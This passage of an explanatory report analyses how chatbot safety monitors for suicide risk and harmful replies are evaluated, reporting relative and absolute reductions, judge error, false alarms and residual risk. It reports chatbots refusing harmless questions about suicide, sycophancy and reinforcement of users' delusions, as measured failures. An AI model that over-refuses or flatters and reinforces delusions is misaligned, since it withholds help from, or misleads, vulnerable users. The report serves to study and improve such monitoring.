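The one in ten is an assumption, chosen only to make the example work. Other assumptions give very different results:

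| Share of detected cases helped | Messages screened per case helped | False alarms per case helped |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 2,000 | 16 |
| 50% | 4,000 | 32 |
| 10% | 20,000 | 160 |
| 1% | 200,000 | 1,600 |
| 0.1% | 2,000,000 | 16,000 |

Raising the monitor's sensitivity from 99% to 100% would reduce the number needed to screen by only 1%, while doubling the share of detected cases that are helped would halve it. A company with an accurate monitor may therefore do more good by improving what happens after a flag than by improving the monitor.

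A flag helps only if things would have gone worse without it. In the Ash audit, the chatbot nearly always gave crisis resources when the classifier missed a case, so a banner might have added little. SHIELD's developers assumed that each flagged reply meant one harm removed, but didn't test this. The formula also counts messages, whereas a study of benefits should count people.

### What people do after seeing a helpline number

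The most relevant trial took place on Koko, an app where people post about their problems and other users reply. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) randomly assigned 39,450 new users to two groups. Koko's classifiers, with human moderators for uncertain cases, then flagged 1,580 of them as possibly in crisis.

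All flagged users saw a list of crisis services. Koko also asked one group how likely they were to use the services, and only 21.8% answered "very likely". The rest of that group could pick a reason for their reluctance and read a short reply to it. For example, those who feared a visit from the police learned that this happens in less than 1% of cases. Several hours later, Koko asked whether people had tried any of the services.

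Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, tested the same idea on the Dutch suicide prevention helpline's website. They randomised 1,222 visitors who had severe suicidal thoughts but were not very likely to contact the helpline. One group read a message tailored to their reason for not calling, and the other read the site's usual advice. The researchers then recorded who clicked a link to the helpline.

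| | With the extra message | Without it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Koko: said they used a service, among those who answered the follow-up | 48.9% | 39.8% |
| Koko: the same people as a share of everyone flagged | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Dutch helpline: clicked the link, among those who finished the trial | 33.1% | 35.7% |

Only 41% of the flagged Koko users answered the follow-up. The second row counts the rest as not having used a service, which gives a more cautious difference of 4.4 percentage points (95% interval roughly 0.6 to 8.2). If a similar message had the same effect on a chatbot's at-risk users, the monitor in the example would have to screen about 46,000 messages for each extra person who contacted a service, and that person might not benefit from the contact.

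The Dutch message had no detectable effect on clicks, but it raised people's stated likelihood of contacting the helpline later from 2.55 to 2.78 on a five-point scale. This difference between clicks and stated intentions is a reason to be careful with Koko's result, which depends on what people said they had done. The trials don't directly contradict each other, though, because the Dutch one counted only immediate clicks, while Koko's users had several hours to act.

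Neither trial measured the effect of a helpline prompt by itself, because both groups in each trial received one. Normally, fewer than 10% of people who take the website's self-test go on to the page about contacting the helpline, but about a third of those who finished the Dutch trial clicked the link. This may mean that a prominent button at the right moment matters more than the wording around it, but people who volunteer for a trial and finish it may also be unusually willing to click.

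Zuromski and colleagues report that nobody has publicly shown how often young people use the crisis resources that chatbots offer, and that the companies don't release their click data. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani and Nguyen (2025) collected 53 accounts from people who had turned to a chatbot in a mental-health crisis. According to Zuromski and colleagues, none of those people reported using a crisis line, even though chatbots had referred them to one. This is discouraging, but we can't estimate the rate among all users from 53 volunteers.

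Some people who ignore a banner may still accept help in another form. *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* found that many people who searched for suicide-related terms clicked on an advertisement offering help, although a helpline banner was probably already on the page.

### Whether helplines save lives

If a banner does lead someone to call a helpline, the call may help. Gould and colleagues interviewed 437 suicidal adults who had called the main American helpline in 2020 or 2021. Nearly 98% said the call had helped them, and 88.1% said it had stopped them from killing themselves.

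These figures are encouraging but probably too high. Counselors did not invite callers who needed emergency services, and the interviewers couldn't speak to anyone who had died. The study also had no comparison group, so some callers may have credited the call with an improvement that would have happened anyway. In an earlier study of helpline callers, 43.2% had suicidal thoughts again in the following weeks.

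In July 2022, the same helpline replaced its ten-digit number with 988 as part of a $1.5 billion expansion. Harvard Gazette's *Simpler is better when it comes to saving lives* (2026) describes a study by Vishal Patel and colleagues, which found that after the change there were 4,372 fewer suicides among people aged 15 to 34 than expected from the earlier trend, a difference of 11%.

| | Rise in calls | Fall in suicide deaths |
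|---|---:|---:|
| Ten states with the largest rise in calls | 146.2% | 18.2% |
| Ten states with the smallest rise in calls | 23.6% | 10.6% |

Britain made no similar change and saw no comparable fall. The result also held when the researchers left the pandemic years out of the trend.

This is some of the best evidence that a helpline can prevent deaths, but the states were not randomly assigned. In Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline*, Michiko Ueda-Ballmer of Syracuse University notes that states where more people called may also have invested more in other kinds of prevention. Deaths fell by 10.6% even where calls rose least, so much of the decline may have had other causes. The effect also looked small when the researchers first analyzed all ages together, and splitting data into groups makes a chance finding more likely.

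Even if 988 caused the whole decline, we couldn't assume that a chatbot banner would have the same effect. The expansion gave the helpline more staff as well as a shorter number. A banner that sends more people to a helpline without more staff could make everyone wait longer.

### The studies that are missing

No published trial appears to have compared chatbot users who received a banner, a parental alert or a police visit with similar users who did not. Only one of the 11 studies in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* was a randomised trial with results, and it was a pilot of a chatbot built for emergency departments, not a test of a monitor.

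Withholding a helpline number from suicidal people would be hard to defend, but a company could run a trial comparing its usual helpline banner with a stronger offer of help. Zuromski and colleagues suggest a "warm handoff", in which the chatbot connects the user directly to a human counsellor. If 16% of users contact a service after the banner and 20% after the stronger offer, the trial would need about 1,400 at-risk users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

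A trial that measured deaths would have to be far larger. If one person in 270 would die within a year without the intervention, and the intervention prevented a tenth of those deaths, each group would need about 400,000 people. ChatGPT may have enough at-risk users, but OpenAI would also have to find out which of them had died, which would be difficult and intrusive.

A company could estimate a flag's effect without withholding any help it now gives. Users who score just above the threshold for a flag should be much like those who score just below it, so the company could compare what the two groups do next. The estimate would apply only to borderline cases, and the company would still need a way to find out what users do after they leave the chat.

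### The harms of false alarms

A false alarm can interrupt a useful conversation. The interruption is worse than a minor annoyance if the monitor blocks a reply to someone who is grieving or trying to help a friend. Zuromski and colleagues cite research in which many chatbots refused to discuss even harmless questions such as "What is suicide?", and a monitor with a low threshold could block answers to the same questions.

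A referral elsewhere can also hurt people in real distress. Ajmani and Nguyen found that people turned to chatbots because they couldn't get professional help or were afraid of burdening others. Zuromski and colleagues report that some of them found being referred to a crisis line distressing.

Alerts and human review expose private matters, sometimes those of a third person. Of the 1,580 users that Koko flagged, 264 said they were posting about somebody else. If a teenager asks a chatbot how to support a suicidal friend, a mistaken alert could make the teenager's parents think their own child is suicidal and lead them to discover the friend's secret.

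False alarms are sometimes hard to identify. Another 281 flagged Koko users said they were not in crisis, but 40.7% of those who answered the follow-up said they had used a crisis service. Some had probably denied a real crisis. Any who were not in crisis may have used a counsellor's time unnecessarily.

An unneeded police visit is among the most serious results of a false alarm. It can frighten the person and sometimes lead to a forced hospital stay. *The Problem With 988* (2024), a report by Trans Lifeline, which runs its own helpline, criticises 988 for interventions without consent, including police involvement and forced hospitalisation. Scientific American cites a 2024 white paper that found involuntary rescues are rare.

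If a company sent the police after every flag in the example, there would be about 160 needless visits for each person helped. Reviewers who cleared 98% of the false alarms and recognised 95% of the real cases would reduce that to between three and four. Both figures assume that a police visit helps one in ten of the people truly at risk, which nobody has shown. A visit could also make some of them worse off.

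Fear of such visits may stop people from asking for help. Of the Koko users who were reluctant to contact a crisis service, 42.5% said they didn't want anyone to call the police. In an earlier study that Jaroszewski and colleagues cite, about 40% of suicidal callers to crisis lines said fear of hospitalisation was a barrier to getting help.

If users expect a chatbot to report them, some will stop telling it about suicidal thoughts. Suppose 500 at-risk users would confide in a chatbot, its monitor flags 99% of them, and the company's response helps a tenth of those flagged, or about 50 people. The company then introduces a more drastic response, and 100 of the 500 decide to say nothing. The monitor now flags 396 people, so the new response would have to help 12.5% of them, instead of 10%, to help as many as before. The 100 who kept quiet would also lose any support the chatbot might have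 given them. The monitor's test results would not show any of this, because its sensitivity among users who confide would still be 99%.

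## What does a claimed percent reduction mean, and how should it be reported?

A claim such as "65% fewer harmful responses" compares the rates before and after a change but gives neither rate, so it can describe a large improvement or a tiny one.

### Relative and absolute reduction

If the rate of harmful responses falls from a to b, there are two ways to state the difference:

absolute reduction = a − b

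relative reduction = (a − b) / a

The absolute reduction is in percentage points. The relative reduction is a share of the starting rate, and it is 65% in every row of this table.

| Rate of bad responses before | Rate after | Absolute reduction | Responses per bad response avoided |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 40% | 14% | 26 points | 4 |
| 10% | 3.5% | 6.5 points | 15 |
| 1% | 0.35% | 0.65 points | 154 |

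The last column is one divided by the absolute reduction. Doctors call it the number needed to treat.

Absolute reductions also depend on the denominator, as the failure rates in the Ash audit did. Suppose 0.05% of messages show signs of suicide risk and the chatbot answers 10% of those badly. The same 65% relative reduction in bad answers is then an absolute reduction of 6.5 percentage points among the at-risk messages, but only about 0.003 points among all messages.

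Medical researchers have found that relative figures on their own mislead people. Gigerenzer and colleagues, in *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics*, give the example of mammography, where many people don't realise that a 25% lower risk of dying from breast cancer means one fewer death per 1,000 women. These figures imply about four deaths per 1,000 women without screening and three with it.

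Doctors, too, are more inclined to prescribe a drug when told that it cuts the risk of death by 50% than when told that it lowers the risk from 2% to 1%, although both descriptions fit the same drug, according to *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation of Absolute Risk*. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* notes that relative reductions seem larger than absolute ones, particularly when the starting risk is small, as it is for most harms in chatbot conversations.

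Relative figures are useful because they tend to vary less between populations than absolute ones. A doctor can multiply a relative reduction by a patient's risk to estimate the benefit for that patient, and a company that knows its rate of bad responses can do the same. But readers who don't know the starting rate can't make this estimate.

The simplest remedy is to publish both rates, so readers can calculate either kind of reduction. *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction* cites a review in which people judged a treatment's effect more accurately when shown the percentages with and without it. The number needed to treat is a poorer choice for the public, because several studies suggest that patients don't understand it well.

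### SHIELD's reduction is its sensitivity

Ben-Zion and colleagues reported that SHIELD, a monitor for harmful behaviour by companion chatbots, cut concerning content by 50% to 79% while preserving 95% of appropriate interactions.

The test used 100 invented prompts. Ninety covered the five patterns that SHIELD is meant to detect, and the other ten were ordinary technical questions. Some of the ninety were respectful questions about emotional topics, and others were deliberate attempts to provoke a bad reply. Each of the five chatbots was given every prompt once. Two requests failed, which left 498 replies, and 64 of those were harmful.

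SHIELD flagged 38 of the 64. The researchers counted those as dealt with, so the rate of harmful content fell from 64 in 498 (12.9%) to 26 in 498 (5.2%). That is an absolute reduction of 7.6 points and a relative reduction of 59.4%.

The sensitivity was also 59.4%, and this is not a coincidence. If the harmful share is p and the monitor removes every harmful reply it flags, the share left over is p × (1 − sensitivity), so:

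relative reduction = [p − p × (1 − sensitivity)] / p = sensitivity

Both rates describe the same 498 chatbot replies, but the "after" rate leaves out the ones SHIELD caught, so the chatbots did not behave any better. SHIELD responds to a harmful reply with a warning message, and if the warning protected users only half the time, harm would fall by about 30%.

Because this kind of reduction is sensitivity, a monitor can increase it by flagging more replies of every kind. Flagging every reply would achieve a 100% reduction, and flagging half of them at random would achieve about 50%. The reduction therefore means little without the false-alarm rate. It also matters which quantity fell. SHIELD's figure is a fall in unflagged harmful replies, whereas the 85% cut in Fable 5's biology fallbacks was a fall in flags.

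### The range from 50% to 79%

The published rates for each chatbot imply the following counts.

| Chatbot | Harmful replies | Flagged | Relative reduction | Specificity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 16 | 8 | 50% | 95.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13 | 7 | 54% | 100% |
| Kimi K2 | 11 | 6 | 55% | 97.7% |
| Llama Scout 4 17B | 10 | 6 | 60% | 96.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14 | 11 | 79% | 83.7% |

The ends of the 50% to 79% range are 8 out of 16 and 11 out of 14. Their 95% confidence intervals are about 28% to 72% and 52% to 92%, which overlap a lot. If SHIELD were equally sensitive to both chatbots' harmful replies, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in seven. Most of the range could therefore be due to chance rather than to differences in SHIELD's performance across chatbots.

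The difference in specificity is much harder to attribute to chance. Gemma's replies produced at least 13 of SHIELD's 22 false alarms. The exact number is uncertain because one harmless reply got no verdict after a technical failure, and the paper doesn't identify which chatbot wrote it. SHIELD intervened in about a quarter of Gemma's replies, compared with 12 of GPT-4.1's 100. Gemma therefore had both the most impressive reduction and the most interference with harmless replies.

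The overall figure of 59.4% is more reliable, with an interval of 47.1% to 70.5%. But this interval treats the 498 replies as independent, even though all five chatbots answered the same 100 prompts. If a few prompts produced most of the 64 cases, the test contains less information than 64 independent cases would, and the correct interval is wider.

Ben-Zion and colleagues suggest that regulators could require monitors to achieve a 50% reduction in inappropriate content while preserving 90% of appropriate content. Including both numbers is sensible because the second would rule out a monitor that flags everything. On Gemma's replies, SHIELD would have passed the first requirement and failed the second. But a regulator would also need to specify the size of the test. The interval for SHIELD's overall reduction includes values below 50%, so this test can't establish that SHIELD meets the first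 requirement. To establish that with the same hit rate, the test would have needed about 110 harmful replies, or roughly 850 conversations like these.

The reduction also depended on how detailed SHIELD's instructions were. The most detailed version achieved the headline 59.4%, a shorter one 46.9%, and one that only named the five patterns 29.7%. If the researchers chose the most detailed version after seeing these results, the headline figure is probably a little too high, and a fresh set of prompts would be a fairer test.

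### SHIELD at a realistic prevalence

About 13% of the replies in SHIELD's test were harmful, because the researchers wrote many of the prompts to provoke harmful replies. The rate in ordinary use is unknown. The next table uses 0.15%, OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly ChatGPT users who may be emotionally reliant on it. This is only a rough stand-in, because it is a share of users, not replies.

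| Per million replies | Prevalence in the test | Prevalence 0.15% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful replies | 129,000 | 1,500 |
| Caught | 76,500 | 890 |
| False alarms | 44,300 | 50,700 |
| PPV | 63.3% | 1.7% |
| Absolute reduction | 7.6 points | 0.09 points |
| Relative reduction | 59.4% | 59.4% |

In the test, almost two-thirds of SHIELD's flags were correct. At a prevalence of 0.15%, there would be 57 false alarms for each correct flag, but the claimed reduction would be the same. The ratio could be even worse in practice, because manipulation that builds up over weeks is probably harder to spot than a single reply to a provocative prompt.

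### OpenAI's figures from October 2025

OpenAI's best-known claim is that an update to GPT-5 led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's desired behaviour. It published three kinds of evidence for the improvement, in three kinds of conversation.

| | Psychosis, mania and similar | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fall in bad responses in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
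| Fall according to clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Responses in the clinicians' comparison | 677 | 630 | 507 |
| Automated test score before | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Automated test score after | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| Fall in bad responses implied by the test scores | 89% | 61% | 94% |

All the evidence points in the same direction, which is a good reason to think ChatGPT improved. But the percentages can't be compared directly, because the rows measure different things. The figures for real use and the test scores compare the October model with the August version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o, an older model. The clinicians also judged a selection of difficult conversations, while the figures for real use come from users' actual conversations.

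The production figures are the most relevant to users, but OpenAI didn't publish the rate of bad responses before or after the update. The 65% reduction fits every row in this section's first table, whether the rate fell from 40% to 14% or from 1% to 0.35%. For suicide and self-harm, OpenAI attributes the fall in bad responses to additional safeguards as well as the improved model, so we can't tell from this figure how much the model itself improved.

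A rate can also fall because the denominator changes. Suppose a company finds 1,000 conversations about serious distress, and its chatbot handles 200 of them badly. The company then improves its detection and also finds 1,000 milder conversations, of which the chatbot handles 20 badly. The failure rate drops from 20% to 11%, a relative reduction of 45%, though the chatbot is no better. OpenAI has not said this happened, but it expects its definitions and methods to change. Publishing the counts would let readers check whether the denominator had changed.

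Without the rates, readers can't calculate the uncertainty in the clinicians' results either. Suppose half of the 677 responses about psychosis, mania and similar problems came from each model. If GPT-4o's rate of undesired responses was 40%, a 39% reduction has a 95% interval of roughly 23% to 51%. If GPT-4o's rate was 10%, the interval runs from a slight increase to a 64% reduction.

### Test scores that start low by design

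The largest improvement in the table, from 27% to 92%, comes from an automated test. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the test is designed to focus on cases the company's existing models handled badly, and that language models grade the results.

This is a sensible way to find and fix weaknesses, but it exaggerates the difference between an old model and a new one. Suppose two equally good models each fail on 100 of 1,000 prompts, and 50 of those prompts are the same. A test built from the first model's failures would score the first model 0% and the second 50%. A test built from the second model's failures would reverse the scores.

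Luck can add to the effect. If a model fails at random on 10% of prompts, then on a second run it will pass about 90% of the prompts it failed, even if it hasn't improved. OpenAI ran the August model on the new tests after building them, which may have removed some of this luck but would not have removed the bias towards the old models' weaknesses.

Older tests in the same document show smaller gains. The share of acceptable responses rose from 87.4% to 93.3% when users expressed an intent to harm themselves, and from 80.5% to 89.0% when they asked for instructions. In relative terms, unacceptable responses fell by 47% and 44%. OpenAI deliberately made these tests difficult too, and warns that none of the error rates represent average traffic.

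### What "improved by 50%" could mean

In May 2026, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had become better at noticing risk that emerges gradually. In long test conversations, its "safe-response performance" improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, the improvements for GPT-5.5 Instant were 39% and 52%. OpenAI gave no starting value for any of the four figures.

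"Improved by 50%" has at least three possible meanings.

| Meaning | Safe responses before | Safe responses after | Fall in unsafe responses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Half as many safe responses again | 60% | 90% | 75% |
| Half as many safe responses again | 20% | 30% | 12.5% |
| A rise of 50 percentage points | 40% | 90% | 83% |
| Half as many unsafe responses | 90% | 95% | 50% |

The first meaning is probably the most natural one, and it limits what the missing starting score could have been. A score can't exceed 100%, so one that rose by half can't have started above 66.7%. On that reading, ChatGPT had been giving an unsafe response in at least a third of the long conversations about suicide and self-harm. The same reasoning gives at least 28% when the topic came up across several conversations. Both limits apply only to deliberately difficult tests, so they don't measure how often ChatGPT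 failed ordinary users.

The percentages also depend on whether a company counts successes or failures. In the October 2025 test on suicide and self-harm, the score rose from 77% to 91%, which is an 18% increase in good responses or a 61% reduction in bad ones. The smaller of the May figures could therefore describe the greater reduction in risk. For example, a 16% rise from 80% to 93% would remove nearly two-thirds of the unsafe responses, while a 50% rise from 40% to 60% would remove only a third.

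### Anthropic's absolute and relative scores

Anthropic's December 2025 post on user wellbeing includes both kinds of figure. For suicide and self-harm, it gives the percentage of appropriate responses for new and old models, and its chart of the longer test scenarios shows 95% confidence intervals. Subtracting each score from 100% gives the failure rates. The older model in every row is Claude Opus 4.1.

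| Test | Newer model | Failures before | Failures after | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Single messages with clear risk | Opus 4.5 | 2.8% | 1.4% | 1.4 points | 50% |
| Longer scenarios | Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 22% | 22 points | 50% |
| Longer scenarios | Opus 4.5 | 44% | 14% | 30 points | 68% |
| Real conversations already under way | Opus 4.5 | 64% | 9% | 55 points | 86% |

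The first two rows have the same relative reduction, but the second means far more failures were avoided. Readers can see this only because Anthropic published the scores. The last row comes from a test in which the model took over conversations that older Claude models had sometimes handled badly, so its high starting rate doesn't describe normal use.

Anthropic reported only relative results for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and labelled its chart accordingly. The newer models scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and on encouraging users' delusions. Anthropic also wrote that it had previously considered Opus 4.1's rates very low, so the absolute improvement may be small. If a model was sycophantic in 2% of test conversations, an 85% reduction would be only 1.7 percentage points.

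A second test of sycophancy did have absolute results, and they were less favorable. When the models took over older conversations, Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately only 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic had not selected conversations that had gone wrong, so these figures aren't comparable with those from the test on suicide and self-harm. Anthropic acknowledged that all three models had significant room for improvement, which a reader could not tell from "70–85% lower" alone.

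Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published absolute rates for old and new models in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users in a mental-health crisis. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The relative reduction is anywhere from 48% to 98%, depending on which models one compares, but the absolute rates also show that at least one new model still failed in about a third of the conversations.

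Many of Transluce's 157 simulated users were difficult cases by design, so its rates are not rates for ordinary users. Transluce could test the older models only through the developer interface, and they may have behaved differently in the consumer apps. The advantage of Transluce's figures over the companies' own is that Transluce ran the same simulated users on every model and released the transcripts.

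Outsiders may soon be able to make more comparisons like this. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026) announced an open benchmark developed with more than 80 licensed mental-health experts. Anyone with access to two versions of a model could use it to score both on the same conversations.

### How an imperfect judge distorts a reduction

Most of these results depend on a judge, often a language model, that labels each response as good or bad. As with any flag rate, the share it labels bad includes false alarms as well as the bad responses it catches.

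Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and an update reduces bad responses by 65%.

| True rate before and after | Judge's rate before and after | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---:|
| 40% to 14% | 39.0% to 16.9% | 57% |
| 10% to 3.5% | 13.5% to 8.0% | 41% |
| 1% to 0.35% | 5.9% to 5.3% | 9% |

In the middle row, the 13.5% consists of 9 points of bad responses that the judge caught and 4.5 points of false alarms. After the update, the caught bad responses fall to 3.15 points, a 65% reduction, but the false alarms rise slightly to 4.8 points because there are more good responses for the judge to wrongly flag. The total therefore falls by less than 65%, and the gap is larger when bad responses are rarer.

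The judge's misses don't distort the percent reduction in this way. If a judge had perfect specificity but caught only half of the bad responses, the measured rate would fall from 5% to 1.75%, which is still a 65% reduction. The absolute reduction, however, would be only half its true size.

To recover the true relative reduction, subtract the false-alarm rate from the judge's starting rate:

true relative reduction = fall in judge's rate / (judge's starting rate − false-alarm rate)

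In the example, this is 5.5 / (13.5 − 5), or 65%. The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of the false-alarm rate.

| Assumed specificity | Corrected relative reduction | Corrected absolute reduction |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 93% | 85% | 6.7 points |
| 95% | 65% | 6.5 points |
| 97% | 53% | 6.4 points |

A company that checked the judge on 460 good responses would have an uncertainty of about two points either way. This makes the relative reduction very uncertain but hardly affects the absolute one. When human labels are limited, Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample and then concentrating on whichever type of response contributes more uncertainty. When bad responses are rare, that will usually be the good ones.

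Real judges may be less accurate than the one in the example. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, reports that its automated judge agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of the cases the experts reviewed. If such a judge were wrong equally often about good and bad responses, a true fall in bad responses from 10% to 3.5% would appear as a reduction of only 19%.

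Human judges cause the same distortion, which might explain part of the gap between OpenAI's 65% reduction and the 39% to 52% its clinicians found. The clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. If their errors were independent and equally common in both directions, agreement of 74% would mean that each clinician was wrong about 15% of the time. A true fall from 40% to 14%, a 65% reduction, would then look like a 42% reduction. The two results could therefore both be right, though this doesn't prove that the true figure was 65%, because the clinicians also had a different baseline and different conversations.

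So far, the judge's errors have made improvements look smaller, but they can also exaggerate them. Suppose an update leaves the rate of bad responses at 10% but makes them subtler, so that the judge catches 60% of them instead of 90%. The share of responses the judge flags falls from 13.5% to 10.5%, and the company announces a 22% reduction although the true rate has not changed.

Correcting both rates with the same sensitivity and specificity would not solve this, as Fiedler's comparison of two models on biology questions showed. One judge in that comparison had a Youden's index of 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. As a check, Fiedler recommends publishing the difference between the two indices with its confidence interval. An interval that includes zero is reassuring but doesn't prove that the judge performs the same on both models, since a small sample could miss a difference.

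### What a report should contain

Medicine has a checklist for reporting studies of test accuracy, called STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy). *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items that every such study should report, including the intended use of the test, how the researchers found their cases, whether they chose the threshold in advance, and a table of test results against the reference standard. The checklist is meant to let readers judge how biased a study might be and whether its results apply to their own patients.

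An extension for AI, STARD-AI, appeared in September 2025, according to the EQUATOR Network's *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. Under STARD-AI, researchers should also report where the data came from, how people labelled them, how the algorithm was developed, how it performed on outside data, and whether it was fair to different groups (Barioni, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*).

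A checklist doesn't guarantee good reporting. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* examined 74 studies of ultrasound in acute care and found that they reported an average of 19.7 of the checklist's 30 items. STARD-AI is longer, and *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* warns that its length could discourage people from using it.

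A shorter list would cover most of what readers need to assess a claim about a conversational monitor. The next table shows one filled in for SHIELD. The row on outside data and fairness comes from STARD-AI. The rows on before-and-after rates and realistic prevalence are additions, because STARD covers test accuracy, not claims about reductions. The other rows adapt items from STARD 2015.

| What to report | SHIELD |
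|---|---|
| Target harm and intended use | Five harmful patterns in companion chatbots' replies; warns the user |
| Source of the cases | 100 invented prompts, one reply each from five chatbots, in 2025 |
| Version of the monitor, and whether its settings were fixed in advance | Llama Scout 4 17B with the most detailed of three prompts; not stated whether fixed in advance |
| Reference standard | One clinician on the research team; no measure of agreement |
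| Whether the labeller knew the monitor's verdicts | Not stated |
| Mix of mild and severe cases | Not reported |
| Missing results | Two failed chatbot requests and one failed SHIELD request |
| Two-by-two table | 38 caught, 26 missed, 22 false alarms, 411 correctly left alone |
| Sensitivity and specificity, with 95% intervals | 59.4% (47.1–70.5%) and 94.9% (92.4–96.6%) |
| Rates before and after | 12.9% and 5.2%, if every correct flag prevents the harm |
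| PPV at a realistic prevalence | Not reported; about 1.7% at 0.15% |
| Performance on outside data and for different groups | Not tested; English only |
| Harm caused by the monitor | Not measured, since no real users took part |

SHIELD does fairly well on this list. Ben-Zion and colleagues published the two-by-two table, the intervals and most of their materials, so outsiders can recalculate their results. They also acknowledged the single labeller, the invented prompts and the one-reply conversations as limitations. The weakness is the headline, which could have been "SHIELD flagged 38 of 64 harmful replies and 22 of 433 harmless ones in a test with invented prompts."

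For OpenAI's 65% reduction, several of the most important rows would be empty, including the rates before and after the update, the number of conversations and the accuracy of the judge. The two rates alone would show whether the update prevented one bad response in every four at-risk messages or one in every 154, and publishing them would not reveal anything about individual users.

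## How much remaining risk is acceptable, and who decides?

Every monitor misses some harmful cases, and some of the people it catches get no effective help. Safety engineers use the term "residual risk" for the harm that remains with a safeguard in place, and someone has to decide how much of it to accept.

### Calculating the residual risk

For a monitor, the expected number of cases left over is:

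residual risk = volume × prevalence × (1 − sensitivity × share of caught cases helped)

Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day and 0.05% of them, or 500, are harmful. The table compares a monitor with 99% sensitivity, the figure for Verily's filter, to one with 59.4%, the figure for SHIELD. SHIELD looks for a different harm, so its figure is only an example of lower sensitivity.

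| Per day | 99% sensitivity | 59.4% sensitivity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful conversations missed | 5 | 203 |
| Not helped, if half of caught cases are helped | 253 | 352 |
| Not helped, if a tenth of caught cases are helped | 451 | 470 |

The more sensitive monitor misses about a fortieth as many conversations as the other. But if catching a case helps only a tenth of the time, the remaining risk is just 4% lower. A company that reports only the conversations its monitor misses may be leaving out most of the remaining harm.

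The number of misses can also make the risk look greater than it is. In the audit of Ash, the chatbot gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier missed. If the proportion were the same here, the 203 misses would leave about eight users a day without crisis resources.

### The same percentage at different scales

ChatGPT's consumer product lead said in November 2026 that the service had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Sacra, a company that researches private firms. The true number of people may be lower, because someone with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once (Radar Digital, *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, 2026). Character.AI, which hosts chatbots that play characters, is much smaller, with 45 million monthly users in 2025 according to a figure cited in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*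 (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026).

The next table uses OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It assumes that all of Character.AI's monthly users return every week and that the two sensitivities apply per user.

| Service | Weekly users | At risk | Missed at 99% | Missed at 59.4% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A small invented service | 10,000 | 15 | 0.15 | 6 |
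| Character.AI | 45 million | 67,500 | 675 | 27,400 |
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion | 1.8 million | 18,000 | 731,000 |

At 99% sensitivity, the small service would miss about one person every seven weeks, while ChatGPT would miss 18,000 people every week. Many people would tolerate the small service's misses but not ChatGPT's.

It isn't obvious that they should, though. An at-risk user has the same 1% chance of being missed on either service. If 120,000 small services replaced ChatGPT, the total number of misses would stay the same, although no single company's count would be alarming.

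A better reason to demand more of a large service is that improvements cost it less per person. Suppose raising sensitivity from 59.4% to 99% costs $5 million a year, whatever the number of users. The small service would catch about 309 more cases a year, for about $16,000 each. ChatGPT would catch 37 million more, for about 13 cents each. Running costs would narrow this gap but probably not close it. A failure at a large service also affects more people. If ChatGPT's monitor stopped working for a week, 1.8 million at-risk users would go unmonitored, compared with 15 at the small service.

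### From test scores to real use

Outsiders seldom know a product's actual failure rate, so they have to start from test scores. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. They propose multiplying the failure rate by how often people make that kind of request:

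calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use

In one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of harmful requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. In WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the two categories made up 0.05% and 0.14% of queries. The formula gives about 11 unrefused self-harm requests per million queries, and about 69 for hate or toxicity. Estimated exposure is about six times higher for hate or toxicity, although the refusal rates differ by less than three percentage points.

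The formula assumes that the benchmark's requests are as hard to handle as real ones. It also treats refusal as the right response, which is reasonable when somebody asks for instructions but not when a suicidal user asks for support. For requests for support, the share of good responses should replace the refusal rate. If the product has a monitor, the result should also be multiplied by the share of bad replies that the monitor misses. That share must be measured on the chatbot's own failures, because the monitor may be more likely to make mistakes on the same messages that the chatbot handles badly.

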